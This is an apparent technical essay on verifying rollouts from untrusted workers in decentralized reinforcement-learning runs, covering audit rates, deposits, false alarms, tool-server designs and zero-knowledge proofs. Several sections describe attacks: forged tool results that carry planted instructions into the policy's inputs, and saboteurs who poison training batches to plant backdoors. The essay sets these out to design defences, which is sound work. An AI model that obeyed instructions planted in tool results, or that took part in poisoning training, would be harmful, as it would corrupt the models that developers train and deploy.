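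A false score changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the worker reports one wrong answer as correct, that answer's advantage rises to 1.48 and the advantages of the four correct answers fall to 1.48. A validator therefore has to rescore all 16 answers to confirm a single advantage.

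The trainer has no reason to accept reported advantages, because it can compute them from correct scores with a few additions. A bounds check on each value would accept sixteen advantages of 3.87 in one group, even though the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

### Running a stranger's code

Unit tests take more computing, but probably not too much for INTELLECT-2. Programming problems made up 9% of its tasks, so if it drew tasks evenly, about 370 of the 4,096 rollouts in a step would need testing. If each test run took ten seconds on one processor core, 16 cores would finish in about four minutes, well within a 22-minute step.

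The bigger problem is safety. Jaghouar and colleagues ran the tests in sandboxes (closed-off environments) on the workers, and judged this sufficient for simple algorithmic puzzles but not for tasks that need access to files. A worker normally runs programs that the policy wrote, but a validator runs whatever the worker sent, which could be a program built to escape the sandbox or fake a passing test. The validator should therefore run the token checks first and execute only the programs that pass them.

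Test results can also vary between honest machines. A program that finishes just inside a time limit on a fast computer may miss it on a slower one. If the scores differ only for that reason, the organisers can use the validator's score without slashing the worker.

Moving the tests off the workers can also hide the tests and known solutions from them, since a worker needs one or the other to score its own answers. Some grail workers slipped solutions into the openings of their answers. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a related precaution in training a coding model, in which the system adds the tests to the sandbox only after the model has finished. Withholding tests wouldn't help with public problem sets such as MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks that Miahi and Belilovsky used on grail, because a worker can look up the tests.

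Tasks can be broken. In one set of command-line tasks, 6.9% were invalid, and most of those failed a test of their starting state before the model acted. *Train What You Deploy* removes rollouts on invalid tasks from training, because a score of zero would penalize the policy for a fault in the task. With untrusted workers, the validator would have to reproduce the fault, because otherwise a worker could falsely report one to avoid a task.

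### What a forged tool result does

In an agent task, the policy writes a request, such as a search or a command, then reads the result and continues, often for many turns. Training normally excludes these results. For example, *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, masks out the tool responses and trains only on the tokens the policy wrote.

A forged tool result can do harm despite the mask, because it changes what the policy writes next. A worker can forge a search result that contains the solution, and the policy will finish quickly with a correct answer. A saboteur can put an instruction in the result, such as a request to import a certain code library, and the policy then writes the import itself. The fingerprint and the seeded draws still match, because both checks use the forged text as input without verifying it.

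The instruction also weakens the attack. If it raises the probability of the planted word from 0.001 to 0.9, training pushes the policy toward that word about a tenth as strongly. The policy then learns to produce the word mainly when such an instruction is present. It may still learn to obey any instruction in a tool result.

Workers shouldn't supply the mask either. A worker could label reasoning from a different model as a tool result, and a validator that checks only the policy's tokens would skip it.

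### Running the tools on trusted servers

In the safest arrangement, the worker only generates text and sends tool requests to a server that the organisers control. The server runs each tool, returns the result and keeps a copy, which the validator compares with the rollout. The server should allow only one session per assigned rollout, because otherwise a worker could open several and submit the best.

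Several systems already have most of the parts needed for these checks. Prime Intellect's software for agent tasks puts an interception server between the agent's programs and the computers that run the model. This server records every exchange, sets the sampling parameters and can rewrite tool responses, for example to remove a loophole in the scoring. The validator needs any rewritten response, because that was the policy's actual input. The PRIME-RL documentation also describes running each environment as its own server, which the organisers can host separately.

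ORO, a service that evaluates agents submitted by outsiders, uses a similar division for testing rather than training. According to ORO's *Evaluation Lifecycle*, the agent runs in an isolated container and reaches the model, the search service and the simulated environment only through a proxy. At the end, the trusted side closes the session and issues a receipt with the outcome, the reward and the number of steps, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its success.

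The organisers pay for all of this computing. Prime Intellect's interception server handles 32 rollouts by default, so 4,096 simultaneous rollouts would need 128 servers. If each rollout also kept a 2 GB sandbox open, the sandboxes would need about 8 TB of memory. Workers also lose some time, because the GPU must either hold the conversation's KV cache in memory while a tool runs or rebuild it afterwards.

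### Signing and repeating tool results

Signatures reduce the record-keeping. The search service signs each result, the worker includes the signature in the rollout, and the validator can check it in well under a millisecond. The signature has to cover the request, the rollout's identity and the turn number, or the worker could attach a genuine result from another question. This works only if someone other than the worker runs the tool, because a worker running its own Python interpreter could sign false results.

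A validator can replay tool calls without the tool operator's cooperation. It runs the rollout's requests in order in a fresh copy of the environment and compares the results with those in the rollout. Replay suits calculations and fixed collections such as Miahi's 16 million abstracts, although the validator needs the same software and the same index. Live web pages may have changed since the rollout, so the validator can't tell whether a mismatch comes from forgery or an update.

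According to *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, even a trusted cluster can't regenerate a multi-turn rollout bit for bit. Tool calls take a different time on each run, so requests reach the model in a different order. Even for single-turn rollouts, their deterministic mode typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30%. A validator that replays only the tools doesn't need bit-for-bit regeneration, because it keeps the worker's text and checks the tokens separately with a tolerance.

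A validator can check the reward alone with a shorter replay. For software repairs, *Train What You Deploy* extracts the agent's final code changes, applies them to a new sandbox and runs the tests there. A forged message that all tests passed can't raise the score, but it can still have changed what the policy wrote during the rollout. The validator would detect the forgery only by replaying the individual tool calls.

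## How many rollouts must be audited?

Validators can deter a worker that cheats to save money by auditing about 1% of its rollouts, as long as a failed audit costs the worker far more than it saved by cheating. That rate barely hinders a saboteur, who is willing to lose its deposit and needs to get only a few false rollouts to the trainer. To stop a saboteur, the organisers have to check every rollout before training on it and limit the share of a batch that one owner can fill. More checking also produces more false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand could expel nearly every honest worker within two days.

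### The chance that a cheat escapes

Suppose validators audit a randomly chosen share q of the submitted files and recognise every false file they audit. One false file escapes with probability 1 − q, and n false files all escape with probability

(1 − q)^n

| Share audited | 1 false file | 10 false files | 50 false files | 500 false files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically 0 |
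| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Auditing 10% of files therefore misses a worker with 50 false files about 0.5% of the time, but misses a worker with one false file 90% of the time. If an audit recognises only a share d of the false files it checks, q × d replaces q in the formula. If d is 0.5, a 10% audit misses all 50 false files about 8% of the time.

If a worker submits 50 false files together and validators audit 10% of them, about 45 go unexamined. When an audit catches the worker, the organisers therefore have to discard everything it sent for that batch, not just the files that failed.

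Validators are also more likely to catch false rollouts concentrated in a few files if they sample single rollouts instead of whole files. If a worker puts 48 false rollouts into three files of 16, auditing every rollout in 10% of the files misses all 48 of them 73% of the time. Auditing 10% of the rollouts in every file takes the same amount of computing and misses all 48 only 0.6% of the time.

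Workers mustn't be able to predict which jobs validators will audit, and the organisers shouldn't be able to single out workers they dislike. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a selection rule that meets both conditions. The worker and the organisers first sign a receipt for the job. A public source then releases a random number, and software hashes it together with the receipt. If the result falls below a published threshold, validators audit the job. Anyone can repeat the calculation to see which jobs the validators should have audited.

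### The audit rate that makes honesty pay

Let R be the pay for a file, S the worker's deposit and g the computing cost that a cheat saves. A cheating worker gains g, but with probability q × d it loses both the pay and the deposit. Honesty is the better choice if q × d × (R + S) is greater than g, or

q > g / (d × (R + S))

Suppose a worker earns $1 for a file that costs $0.80 to compute honestly. The worker can instead generate the answers with a small model and then run the policy over them. At the speeds assumed earlier, this takes 35% of the computing and saves $0.52. If an audit detects such a file 90% of the time, the necessary audit rate depends mainly on the deposit.

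| Deposit | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| $10 | 5.3% |
| $50 | 1.1% |

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, gave this argument a formal version. Their protocol picks a worker at random to do a job and, with probability p, picks a second worker to repeat it. The first worker doesn't know in advance whether there will be a second. If the results differ, an arbitration process decides who was dishonest, and that worker loses S. Everyone's best choice is to be honest if

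p > C / ((1 − r) × (R + S))

Here C is the full computing cost, because the cheater might compute nothing, and r is the share of the pool that the cheater controls. The second worker also belongs to the cheater with probability r, in which case it confirms the false result. In the example, the required audit rate is 2% for a cheater with 20% of the pool and a $50 deposit.

Under this condition, honesty is the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. This isn't true when checking is voluntary, because if everyone is honest, volunteers find nothing and stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Zhang and Wang avoid this problem by making audits part of the protocol.

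They also assume that two results match only if both workers were honest. To get matching results, they use the same random seed and slower, exactly reproducible arithmetic. As with refereed delegation, the assumption would fail if two owners both skipped the latest checkpoint.

### Grail's ban and its pay rule

Grail punished a failed proof with a ban of about two hours, or 20 of its six-minute windows. A ban costs a worker its profit for that time, so it is a weaker deterrent than a deposit for owners with thin margins.

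The pay rule also affects how well a ban works. Grail's scores grew with the fourth power of a worker's share of the rollouts, so cheating that speeds up a worker raises its pay more than proportionally. Suppose a small worker earns $1 per window and spends $0.80 on computing. If it generates a tenth of its rollouts with a small model, the same machine delivers 7% more rollouts, and its pay rises by 31% under the fourth-power rule.

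Under the hypothetical limit used earlier, validators ban a worker when eight of 32 audited rollouts fail the token test. This worker would reach that limit in about 3% of windows. The table includes the time it would spend banned.

| Pay rule | Average profit per window if honest | Average profit with a tenth of rollouts false |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to rollouts | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| Fourth power of the share | $0.20 | $0.30 |

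The same audits and ban would deter this worker under proportional pay but not under grail's fourth-power rule. A deposit for each identity might discourage owners from splitting their work, as that rule does, without raising the gain from cheating as much.

### Unpaid wages as a deposit

Requiring a deposit keeps out people who have a graphics card but no spare money. Lin and Zhang's scheme instead holds back each payment for a confirmation period, for example seven days, and a worker that fails an audit loses all payments still being held.

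A worker that does more jobs has more unpaid wages at stake, so each job needs a lower chance of an audit. The two effects cancel, so every established worker needs the same number of audits per day. Lin and Zhang assume that a worker who cheats on a job gains the full payment for it and that an audit detects cheating 90% of the time. With a safety factor of two, 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough, whether the worker does 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

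A new worker has no unpaid wages yet, so validators always audit its first job and then lower the audit rate as its unpaid wages build up. Over the first week, validators perform 16 audits for a worker with 200 jobs a day and 26 for one with 20,000. The worker needs a starting deposit of about 11% of one payment.

This scheme was designed for selling inference, where a rare false answer harms one customer, but in training all rollouts update the same policy. The rule also assumes that workers respond to money, and a machine with a corrupt checkpoint doesn't. At 0.32 audits per day, validators would take about three days on average to first audit such a machine. INTELLECT-2's trainer would have completed about 200 steps by then.

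The penalty also has to be large for every failed audit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services that take only part of a worker's deposit and let the worker continue. Suppose the deposit is $100, validators audit 1% of answers, and each failed audit takes 20% of the remaining deposit. The expected loss per false answer is $0.20, so cheating that saves $0.20 per answer gains nothing at first. After one failed audit, the deposit is $80 and the expected loss is $0.16. After five, the expected loss is about $0.07, but cheating still saves $0.20.

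*Repeated-Game Security* applies this analysis to three services, including the one described in *EigenAI* (2026), which expects its penalties to make cheating unprofitable at any reasonable audit rate. But Shang and colleagues calculate that constant cheating would add 5.4% to 8.2% to the income of a worker there with a 95% chance of staying in the service from one day to the next. The gain is 1.5% to 3.9% in the other two services. It disappears if the first failed audit takes the whole deposit. INTELLECT-2 slashed and expelled a worker after one rejected file, so its workers could not keep cheating with a shrinking deposit, though an owner might return under a new address and pay again.

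### A saboteur who accepts the loss

Zhang and Wang's analysis also shows why audits fail against a saboteur. Their model includes the profit a cheater makes when no audit takes place, which for an ordinary cheater is at most the pay. But suppose one accepted false file is worth $10,000 to someone who wants to plant a backdoor. If the pay is $1, computing costs $0.80 and the deposit is $50, honesty is the better choice only if validators audit more than 99.5% of files.

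At lower audit rates, a saboteur can get some false files accepted but loses a deposit when one fails an audit. If validators audit 10% of files, the saboteur gets nine accepted on average before the first failure, so a $50 deposit works out to $5.56 per accepted file. At an audit rate of 1%, the average rises to 99 files, or about $0.51 each.

Lowering the audit rate for established workers makes this worse. Under Lin and Zhang's rule, a worker that has done 2,000 jobs a day for a week is audited on about one job in 6,300. If it then submitted a full INTELLECT-2 batch of 4,096 false rollouts, it would escape detection 56% of the time. If validators caught it, it would lose a week's wages, which a lazy owner would not risk but a saboteur might.

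The organisers can limit the damage by capping what one worker contributes to each batch. INTELLECT-2's batches had 256 prompts. With a limit of two prompts per address, a saboteur would need 32 addresses, each with a deposit, to supply a quarter of the batch, the share used in Gensyn's poisoning experiments. Some of those attacks also worked with a smaller share. The cap works only if addresses cost something, and it turns away useful work from owners of large machines.

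Grail's pay rule had the opposite effect. If one worker supplies 30% of the rollouts and ten others supply 7% each, the fourth-power rule gives the large worker 97% of the total score. Small owners then have little reason to stay, so the trainer depends increasingly on a few large ones.

The trainer's selection of rollouts can also increase a saboteur's share. Grail's workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use. The trainer dropped groups in which every answer had the same reward, then ranked the rest by reward per token and by how much the advantages varied within the group. A worker that knows this rule can submit short correct answers alongside wrong ones to raise its groups' rank. If it supplies 10% of all rollouts and its groups all rank near the top, it could fill about 35% of the batch. The organisers should therefore apply the cap after selection.

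### Checking before training or during it

A false rollout does no harm if the validators reject it before the trainer uses it. INTELLECT-2's trainer loaded only accepted files, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that validation of a file typically finished within a minute. A batch of verified rollouts was ready 22 minutes after the checkpoint transfer in the run with shorter answers and 29 minutes after in the main run, so waiting for validation hardly delayed training.

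The validators were this fast partly because they checked only random subsets of the data. If accepted files contained rollouts that no validator had sampled, a saboteur's false rollout still had the 1 − q chance of getting through. Checking every rollout would have closed this gap, but by the earlier estimates that adds 4% to 25% to the cost of inference, compared with 0.4% to 2.5% for auditing a tenth of them.

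Grail's trainer trained on a window's rollouts while the validators were still checking them. Templar Research accepted that a trusted worker could influence one window of training before being banned. Rollouts the worker wrote during the check would have reached the trainer only in the next window, by which time the ban should have excluded them.

Waiting for the validators would have made the rollouts one window older, which was about three updates in the first run. Rollouts up to eight updates old did no visible harm on grail, so grail could probably have waited. In the later version, with up to eight updates per window, the extra delay would have mattered more.

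In that version, the trainer's buffer held rollouts from several windows. If validators discovered a false rollout late, the trainer would have to find and delete that worker's other rollouts too, or the exposure would last longer than one window. It could also undo the updates by returning to the checkpoint from before the false rollouts arrived. For grail, this would usually have meant losing a few minutes of training.

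### How many honest workers get expelled

If one failed check is enough for expulsion, the chance of losing an honest worker grows with every audited rollout.

If 100 honest workers split INTELLECT-2's batches equally for 100 steps, which takes about a day and a half, each writes 4,096 rollouts. The first row uses the rate that Prime Intellect published for SYNTHETIC-2, based on its 37 slashings.

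| Chance that an honest rollout fails | Expelled if validators check everything | Expelled if they audit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 108,000 | 4 of 100 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 34 |

The organisers can check every rollout without expelling much of the honest pool if they reject each failed rollout but don't expel a worker for a single failure. Mistakenly rejecting one rollout in a thousand wastes almost no work. If validators audit 10% of the rollouts, have an error rate of one in 1,000, and expel a worker only after its third failure, they expel fewer than one honest worker on average, compared with 34 if they expel after the first. A worker that falsifies everything still reaches its third failure after about 30 rollouts. One that falsifies 1% of its rollouts is more than 80% likely to reach it within the 100 steps.

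Allowing several failures helps only if they happen independently. A worker with an unusual GPU may keep failing for the same reason, in which case later failures add no new evidence. The validator would have to repeat the check on the same type of GPU before the organisers confiscated the worker's deposit.

*EigenAI* describes a two-stage procedure of this kind. A few randomly chosen machines run light audits, which can raise suspicion but can't take a worker's deposit. In a formal challenge, a committee repeats the work, and the worker loses money only if enough members agree, for example at least two-thirds. EigenAI's committee requires outputs to match byte for byte, so a mixed pool of GPUs would need a committee that accepts small differences.

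Grail's short bans are less drastic than expulsion, but they can add up. Suppose validators audit 32 of a worker's rollouts per window and one failure leads to a ban. If one in 1,000 honest rollouts failed the audit by mistake, an honest worker would spend nearly 40% of its time banned. To keep its banned time below 1%, the error rate would have to be under about one in 64,000. Templar Research has not published an error rate.

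Lin and Zhang derive a general limit for their unpaid wages. With more wages at stake, the organisers can audit less often, but each false alarm costs an honest worker more. These effects cancel, so what matters is the false-alarm rate f divided by the detection rate d:

f / d ≤ ε / γ

Here ε is the share of income that honest workers will tolerate losing to false alarms, and γ is the gain from cheating as a share of the pay. If workers tolerate losing 1%, a cheat gains the full payment and audits recognise 90% of cheats, then the false-alarm rate f can be at most 0.9%. If f is 0.1%, the highest workable audit rate is nine times the lowest. If f is 1%, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest workers, however long the organisers hold back the pay. Appeals help because they reduce the number of false alarms that end in a penalty.

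This limit is much looser than the one for grail because deterrence needs only a few audits a day. A run that checks every rollout to stop saboteurs needs either a far more accurate check or a rule that tolerates isolated failures.

### What live runs have reported

The main public count of workers that failed a check is still the 37 slashings in SYNTHETIC-2, a run that generated a dataset. Templar Research describes how grail's workers cheated and what penalties they received, but not how many the validators banned.

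Miahi and Belilovsky later ran grail with two 7-billion-weight models and anonymous volunteers who didn't disclose their hardware. Across three runs on each of two tasks, accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 50 percentage points, so any cheating didn't prevent the models from learning. But the results don't include a count of rejected rollouts or banned workers, so readers can't tell whether the checks stopped many cheats or few workers tried to cheat.

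Prime Intellect used no outside workers for INTELLECT-3, so that run added no evidence about strangers' machines.

BeeNet, an inference network that Lin and Zhang use as an example, combines audits with a seven-day hold on pay. In October 2026 they sent it 32 requests. All 16 requests that always took the most probable token gave identical answers for each of the two models. Every request went to machines labelled as the same type of GPU, so this small test provides little evidence about false alarms in a mixed pool and none about how often BeeNet's owners cheat. Lin and Zhang propose that networks publish their detection and false-alarm rates for each model and type of hardware before handing the audits to outsiders.

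Grail's history also shows how a penalty can stop working. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, when Covenant AI left Bittensor, Covenant's founder accused Steeves of suspending token payments to its projects and said he still controls the network. A worker that expects no further pay loses nothing from a two-hour ban, so the same audits would no longer deter it.

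## Can a cryptographic proof replace the audit, and at what cost?

A cryptographic proof can replace the checks on the model, its version and its sampling, but not the checks on scores and tool results. The worker sends a proof that the committed weights, assigned prompt and fixed random draws produce exactly the submitted tokens, and anyone can check it without the weights or a GPU. Sable, a system from late 2026, takes 92.5 seconds on one data-centre GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a model of INTELLECT-2's size. At that speed, proving a training step of 4,096 rollouts would cost about $262. A validator that holds the policy can check the same rollouts by prefill for $2 to $4, so it gains little from a proof unless it has to convince someone else.

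### Fixing the weights

A proof starts with the trainer publishing a commitment to the weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) builds this commitment by treating each column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial.

A column with only two weights, 3 and 5, gives the polynomial 3 + 5x, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If a worker changes the 5 to a 6, the values become 3, 9, 15 and 21, so three of the four change. The polynomial values for two different columns always differ at more than half of the points.

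The software hashes all the values in a tree down to 32 bytes. A validator that then opens a few random positions is very likely to notice a substituted column. Sable opens each column at 153 random positions.

### Replacing the policy with an integer model

A proof needs arithmetic with one exact answer, which floating point doesn't guarantee. Reproducing every rounding step inside a proof would take far too long. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, found that simulating floating point could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

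Proof systems convert the policy to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so every correct program produces the same tokens on any GPU. With a scale of 1/256, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95, because 95/256 is about 0.371. Sable stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127 and each hidden value in 24 bits.

The arithmetic wraps around at a prime, as in TOPLOC's polynomial, but here the prime is 2,130,706,433. Because of the wrapping, a false result that differs from the true one by exactly the prime would pass, so Solberg limits the size of every sum. The longest sum in an ordinary layer adds 32,768 products of at most 127 × 127, which comes to about 529 million, or about a quarter of the prime.

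During development, a random search found false values that passed one of the checks, so Solberg added a limit to exclude them. A mistake like this is more dangerous than a loose threshold in a fingerprint check, because a worker that found it could attach valid proofs to false results.

### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of sums of products. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 2, 0, 1 and 3 by the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adds the results:

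2×1 + 0×2 + 1×3 + 3×4 = 17

The sumcheck protocol lets a validator confirm the 17 without repeating the multiplications.

1. The worker folds each list in half, multiplying the first half by 1 − x and the second by x. The inputs become (2 − x, 3x) and the weights become (1 + 2x, 2 + 2x). Their products add up to g(x) = 2 + 9x + 4x², and the worker sends g.
2. At x = 0 the folded lists are the first halves, and at x = 1 they are the second halves, so g(0) + g(1) must equal the total. The validator checks that 2 + 15 = 17, picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 147.
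3. With x = 5, the lists are (−3, 15) and (11, 12), and their products should add up to 147. The worker folds them again with a new unknown y and sends h(y) = −33 + 195y + 18y². The validator checks that h(0) + h(1) = −33 + 180 = 147, picks y = 2 and computes h(2) = 429.
4. Each list is now a single number, 33 for the inputs and 13 for the weights. The validator checks that 33 × 13 = 429.

The 13 is a fixed mixture of the four weights, 4×1 − 8×2 − 5×3 + 10×4, and the worker proves against the commitment that it used the right weights. The 33 is the same mixture of the inputs, which came from the previous layer. The worker therefore proves that layer next and continues back to the first layer, where the inputs depend only on the tokens.

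Suppose the worker falsely reports 18. To pass the first check, it has to send a different quadratic, such as 2 + 10x + 4x². Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and Sable draws each random x from about 2^124 possibilities, so the worker is almost certainly left with another false number. At x = 5, for example, 2 + 10x + 4x² gives 152 instead of 147. The false number carries through to the last step, where the multiplication doesn't match.

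A sum of four terms takes two rounds, and a sum of a million takes 20. To check a whole matrix product, the protocol first combines all the outputs with random coefficients, which turns thousands of sums into one.

The worker can do all of this without a live validator by deriving each random number from a hash of everything it has written so far, so it can't know x before it has fixed g. But it can change something and try again, so the chance that any one attempt to cheat succeeds has to be tiny. Solberg puts it at about 1 in 2^103.

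### Rounding, softmax and sampling

Sumcheck covers additions and multiplications, but a model also has to round numbers and compute functions such as the exponentials in attention. For these steps, the system uses a fixed public table of permitted input-output pairs, and the worker proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the worker looked up the entries 3, 2 and 3. It reports that it used entry 2 once and entry 3 twice, and the validator compares two sums at a random Z:

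1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3)

If the worker used 7 and the table didn't contain it, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7), and no count could balance that term except at a few values of Z. Sable's table has 67 million rows, and a proof for 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups.

The sampling step uses the same tools. Sable derives the sampling seed from the weight commitment, the prompt, the sampling settings and a random number supplied by the requester. The proof covers every generated token and the stopping rule, so a worker can't redraw a token or cut an answer short. Sampling at temperature 1 added no measurable time to the proof. The worker proves one pass over the finished text instead of thousands of separate decode steps, just as a validator needs only one prefill pass.

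### From zkLLM to Sable and FlashProve

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, shows how much the cost has fallen. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens. If those times grew in proportion to the work, a model of INTELLECT-2's size would have needed 41 minutes for the commitment and 67 minutes for each 4,096-token rollout.

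Solberg's 92.5-second figure is for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, on one RTX PRO 6000. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU, and zkLLM also hid the weights, which Sable doesn't do.

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole answers rather than single tokens, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. At the Gemma 3 speed, proving a 4,096-token rollout would take about 48 minutes. Spreading the proving over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

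Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for people who query a hosted model and can't see its weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Proving took on average about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference in 8-bit floating point, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

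At that speed, the 16.8 million tokens in 4,096 rollouts of 4,096 tokens would take 42 hours on one GPU, less than half of Sable's time. But FlashProve proves much less about a rollout. By default, as Solberg explains, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only that the next token is the most probable one. A worker could generate the window with a small model and use the policy only for the checked token. The default check also doesn't suit sampled rollouts, whose tokens aren't always the most probable. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check the random draws, and it accepts a truncated answer as if it were a complete, shorter one.

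### The price of one INTELLECT-2 step

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover, but the inference in that benchmark was almost entirely fast prefill, with about 4,080 random prompt tokens followed by 16 generated ones. A rollout has a short prompt and thousands of generated tokens. Solberg's software for running the integer model generates about 428 tokens per second when it serves 32 requests at once, so 4,096 tokens take 9.6 seconds of GPU time. A proof therefore takes about ten times as long as generating the rollout.

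The table applies Solberg's measurements to a step of 4,096 rollouts with 4,096 tokens each. All rows use the same type of GPU at $2.50 an hour, and the last column gives the number of GPUs needed to finish within INTELLECT-2's 22-minute step.

| Work | Seconds per rollout | GPU-hours per step | Cost per step | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill with the 16-bit policy | 0.72 | 0.8 | $2 | 3 |
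| Prefill with the integer model | 1.24 | 1.4 | $3.50 | 4 |
| Writing the rollouts with the integer model | 9.6 | 11 | $27 | 30 |
| Sable proofs, one rollout at a time | 92.5 | 105 | $262 | 287 |
| Sable proofs, four rollouts together | 63.3 | 72 | $180 | 196 |

Proving four rollouts together cuts the price from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per rollout, because the work on the weights is shared. However, all prompts in a Sable batch must be the same length, and so must all answers. Rollouts stop at different points, so the unbatched price is more realistic for a training run. INTELLECT-2's rollouts were longer than the benchmark's. At 6,000 tokens each, proving a step would take about 160 GPU-hours and cost roughly $400.

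The workers would do this extra work, so the organisers would have to pay them about ten times as much for each rollout. Like attestation, proofs would exclude the many workers who use gaming cards. Sable's prover runs on one GPU and needs 37 GB of GPU memory plus about 100 GB of host memory, while an RTX 3090 has 24 GB of GPU memory.

A proof for 4,096 tokens also takes up about 141 MB, so a step's 4,096 proofs would total 580 GB. TOPLOC fingerprints take up about 200 MB, even for longer rollouts. A validator needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core to check a proof, so the organisers would need about 58 cores to check all the proofs within the step.

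Workers could instead send proofs only for audited rollouts. The submitted tokens fix what a worker would have to prove, so a worker that used a small model couldn't change its answer after learning which rollouts the organisers had picked. Proving 1% of a step, or 41 rollouts, would cost about $2.60, roughly what the validator would pay to prefill all 4,096 rollouts.

### A new commitment for every checkpoint

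Hosted models may keep the same weights for months, while INTELLECT-2's policy changed every 22 minutes. A commitment to one checkpoint can't be used for the next, so the trainer would have to make a new commitment for each step.

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion weights, and Solberg's comparison gives a more precise 2,324 seconds. A trainer that committed to a policy of that size at every INTELLECT-2 step would fall behind. If the time grows in proportion to model size, committing to 32 billion weights would take about three minutes.

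FlashProve's commitment also has to be replaced after about 16 million requests, because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. This limit wouldn't matter in training, where the trainer would replace the commitment after a few thousand rollouts anyway.

Sable first has to convert the floating-point checkpoint into an integer model, which takes less than four minutes on one GPU, including loading and saving. Committing to that model should add only seconds, because a 32-billion-weight model has about 34 billion numbers to commit. In its longest benchmark, Sable commits to the numbers from a run at about 8 billion per second.

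The conversion could even save enough transfer time to offset the work it adds. The integer weights are about 35 GB, compared with 62 GB for an INTELLECT-2 checkpoint, which would cut the 14-minute transfer to about eight minutes. The trainer should do the conversion and send out the result, because Solberg's conversion program still uses floating point and could produce slightly different weights on another machine.

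With commitments to the weights, a proof establishes exactly which version of the policy the worker ran. A worker with an old checkpoint can't produce a valid proof for the new commitment, even if only a few weights changed. Fingerprints may not detect such a small change.

### The integer model isn't the trained model

A Sable proof covers only the integer model, but the trainer updates a floating-point one. Solberg compared the two on 297,000 positions of Wikipedia text. For Qwen2.5-32B, their most probable next tokens differed at 13.7% of positions, compared with 4.5% between an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version and the 16-bit original. FlashProve's integer model differed from its 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

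Task scores fell less. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 88.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 88.6% for the original, and 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2%.

For training, a change in how the model writes can matter more than a change in its score. In the same mathematics test, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while its integer version began 527 that way. A trainer using the integer version's rollouts would be learning from a style that its own policy rarely uses.

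Sable's 13.7% is higher than the roughly 10% mismatch at which Fanucci and El Hassani's uncorrected training runs collapsed. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a model probably predicts its next token with more confidence in its own answers than in Wikipedia text. An organiser would still have to test the integer model in training before relying on it.

More precision reduces prediction error but makes proofs slower. Solberg found that using 12 bits instead of 8 for the numbers that attention compares removed 37% of the excess prediction error in Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimated that the extra bits would make proofs take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

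Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and found that rounding the numbers passed between layers hurt performance far more than rounding the weights. In several large models, much of the loss came from the lookup table for inverse square roots, and using a finer version of that table alone restored nearly normal performance. Coarser rounding doesn't speed up proofs proportionally, so an organiser gains little by rounding everything as coarsely as possible.

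The mismatch is at least known. If a proof establishes that the published integer model generated the text, the trainer can run that model over the text to compute the probabilities for importance sampling, without relying on the worker's report.

### Proofs about weights that do almost nothing

A proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but not that those weights are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that advertises a large model, keeps the weights secret, and commits to weights that leave most of the model idle. Some layers pass their input on unchanged, or a wide layer uses only a small part of its width. The provider can then compute each answer with as little computation as a small model would need. Its proofs are still valid because the committed weights did produce those answers.

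This doesn't work for a rollout worker, because the trainer makes the commitment from the policy it has just trained. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights for the same reason. The trainer must also publish the integer model's other constants, such as its scales and tables. Solberg warns that a suspected party must never supply these constants, since it could choose its own tables. If a worker finds a faster way to compute exactly the right tokens, the trainer loses nothing.

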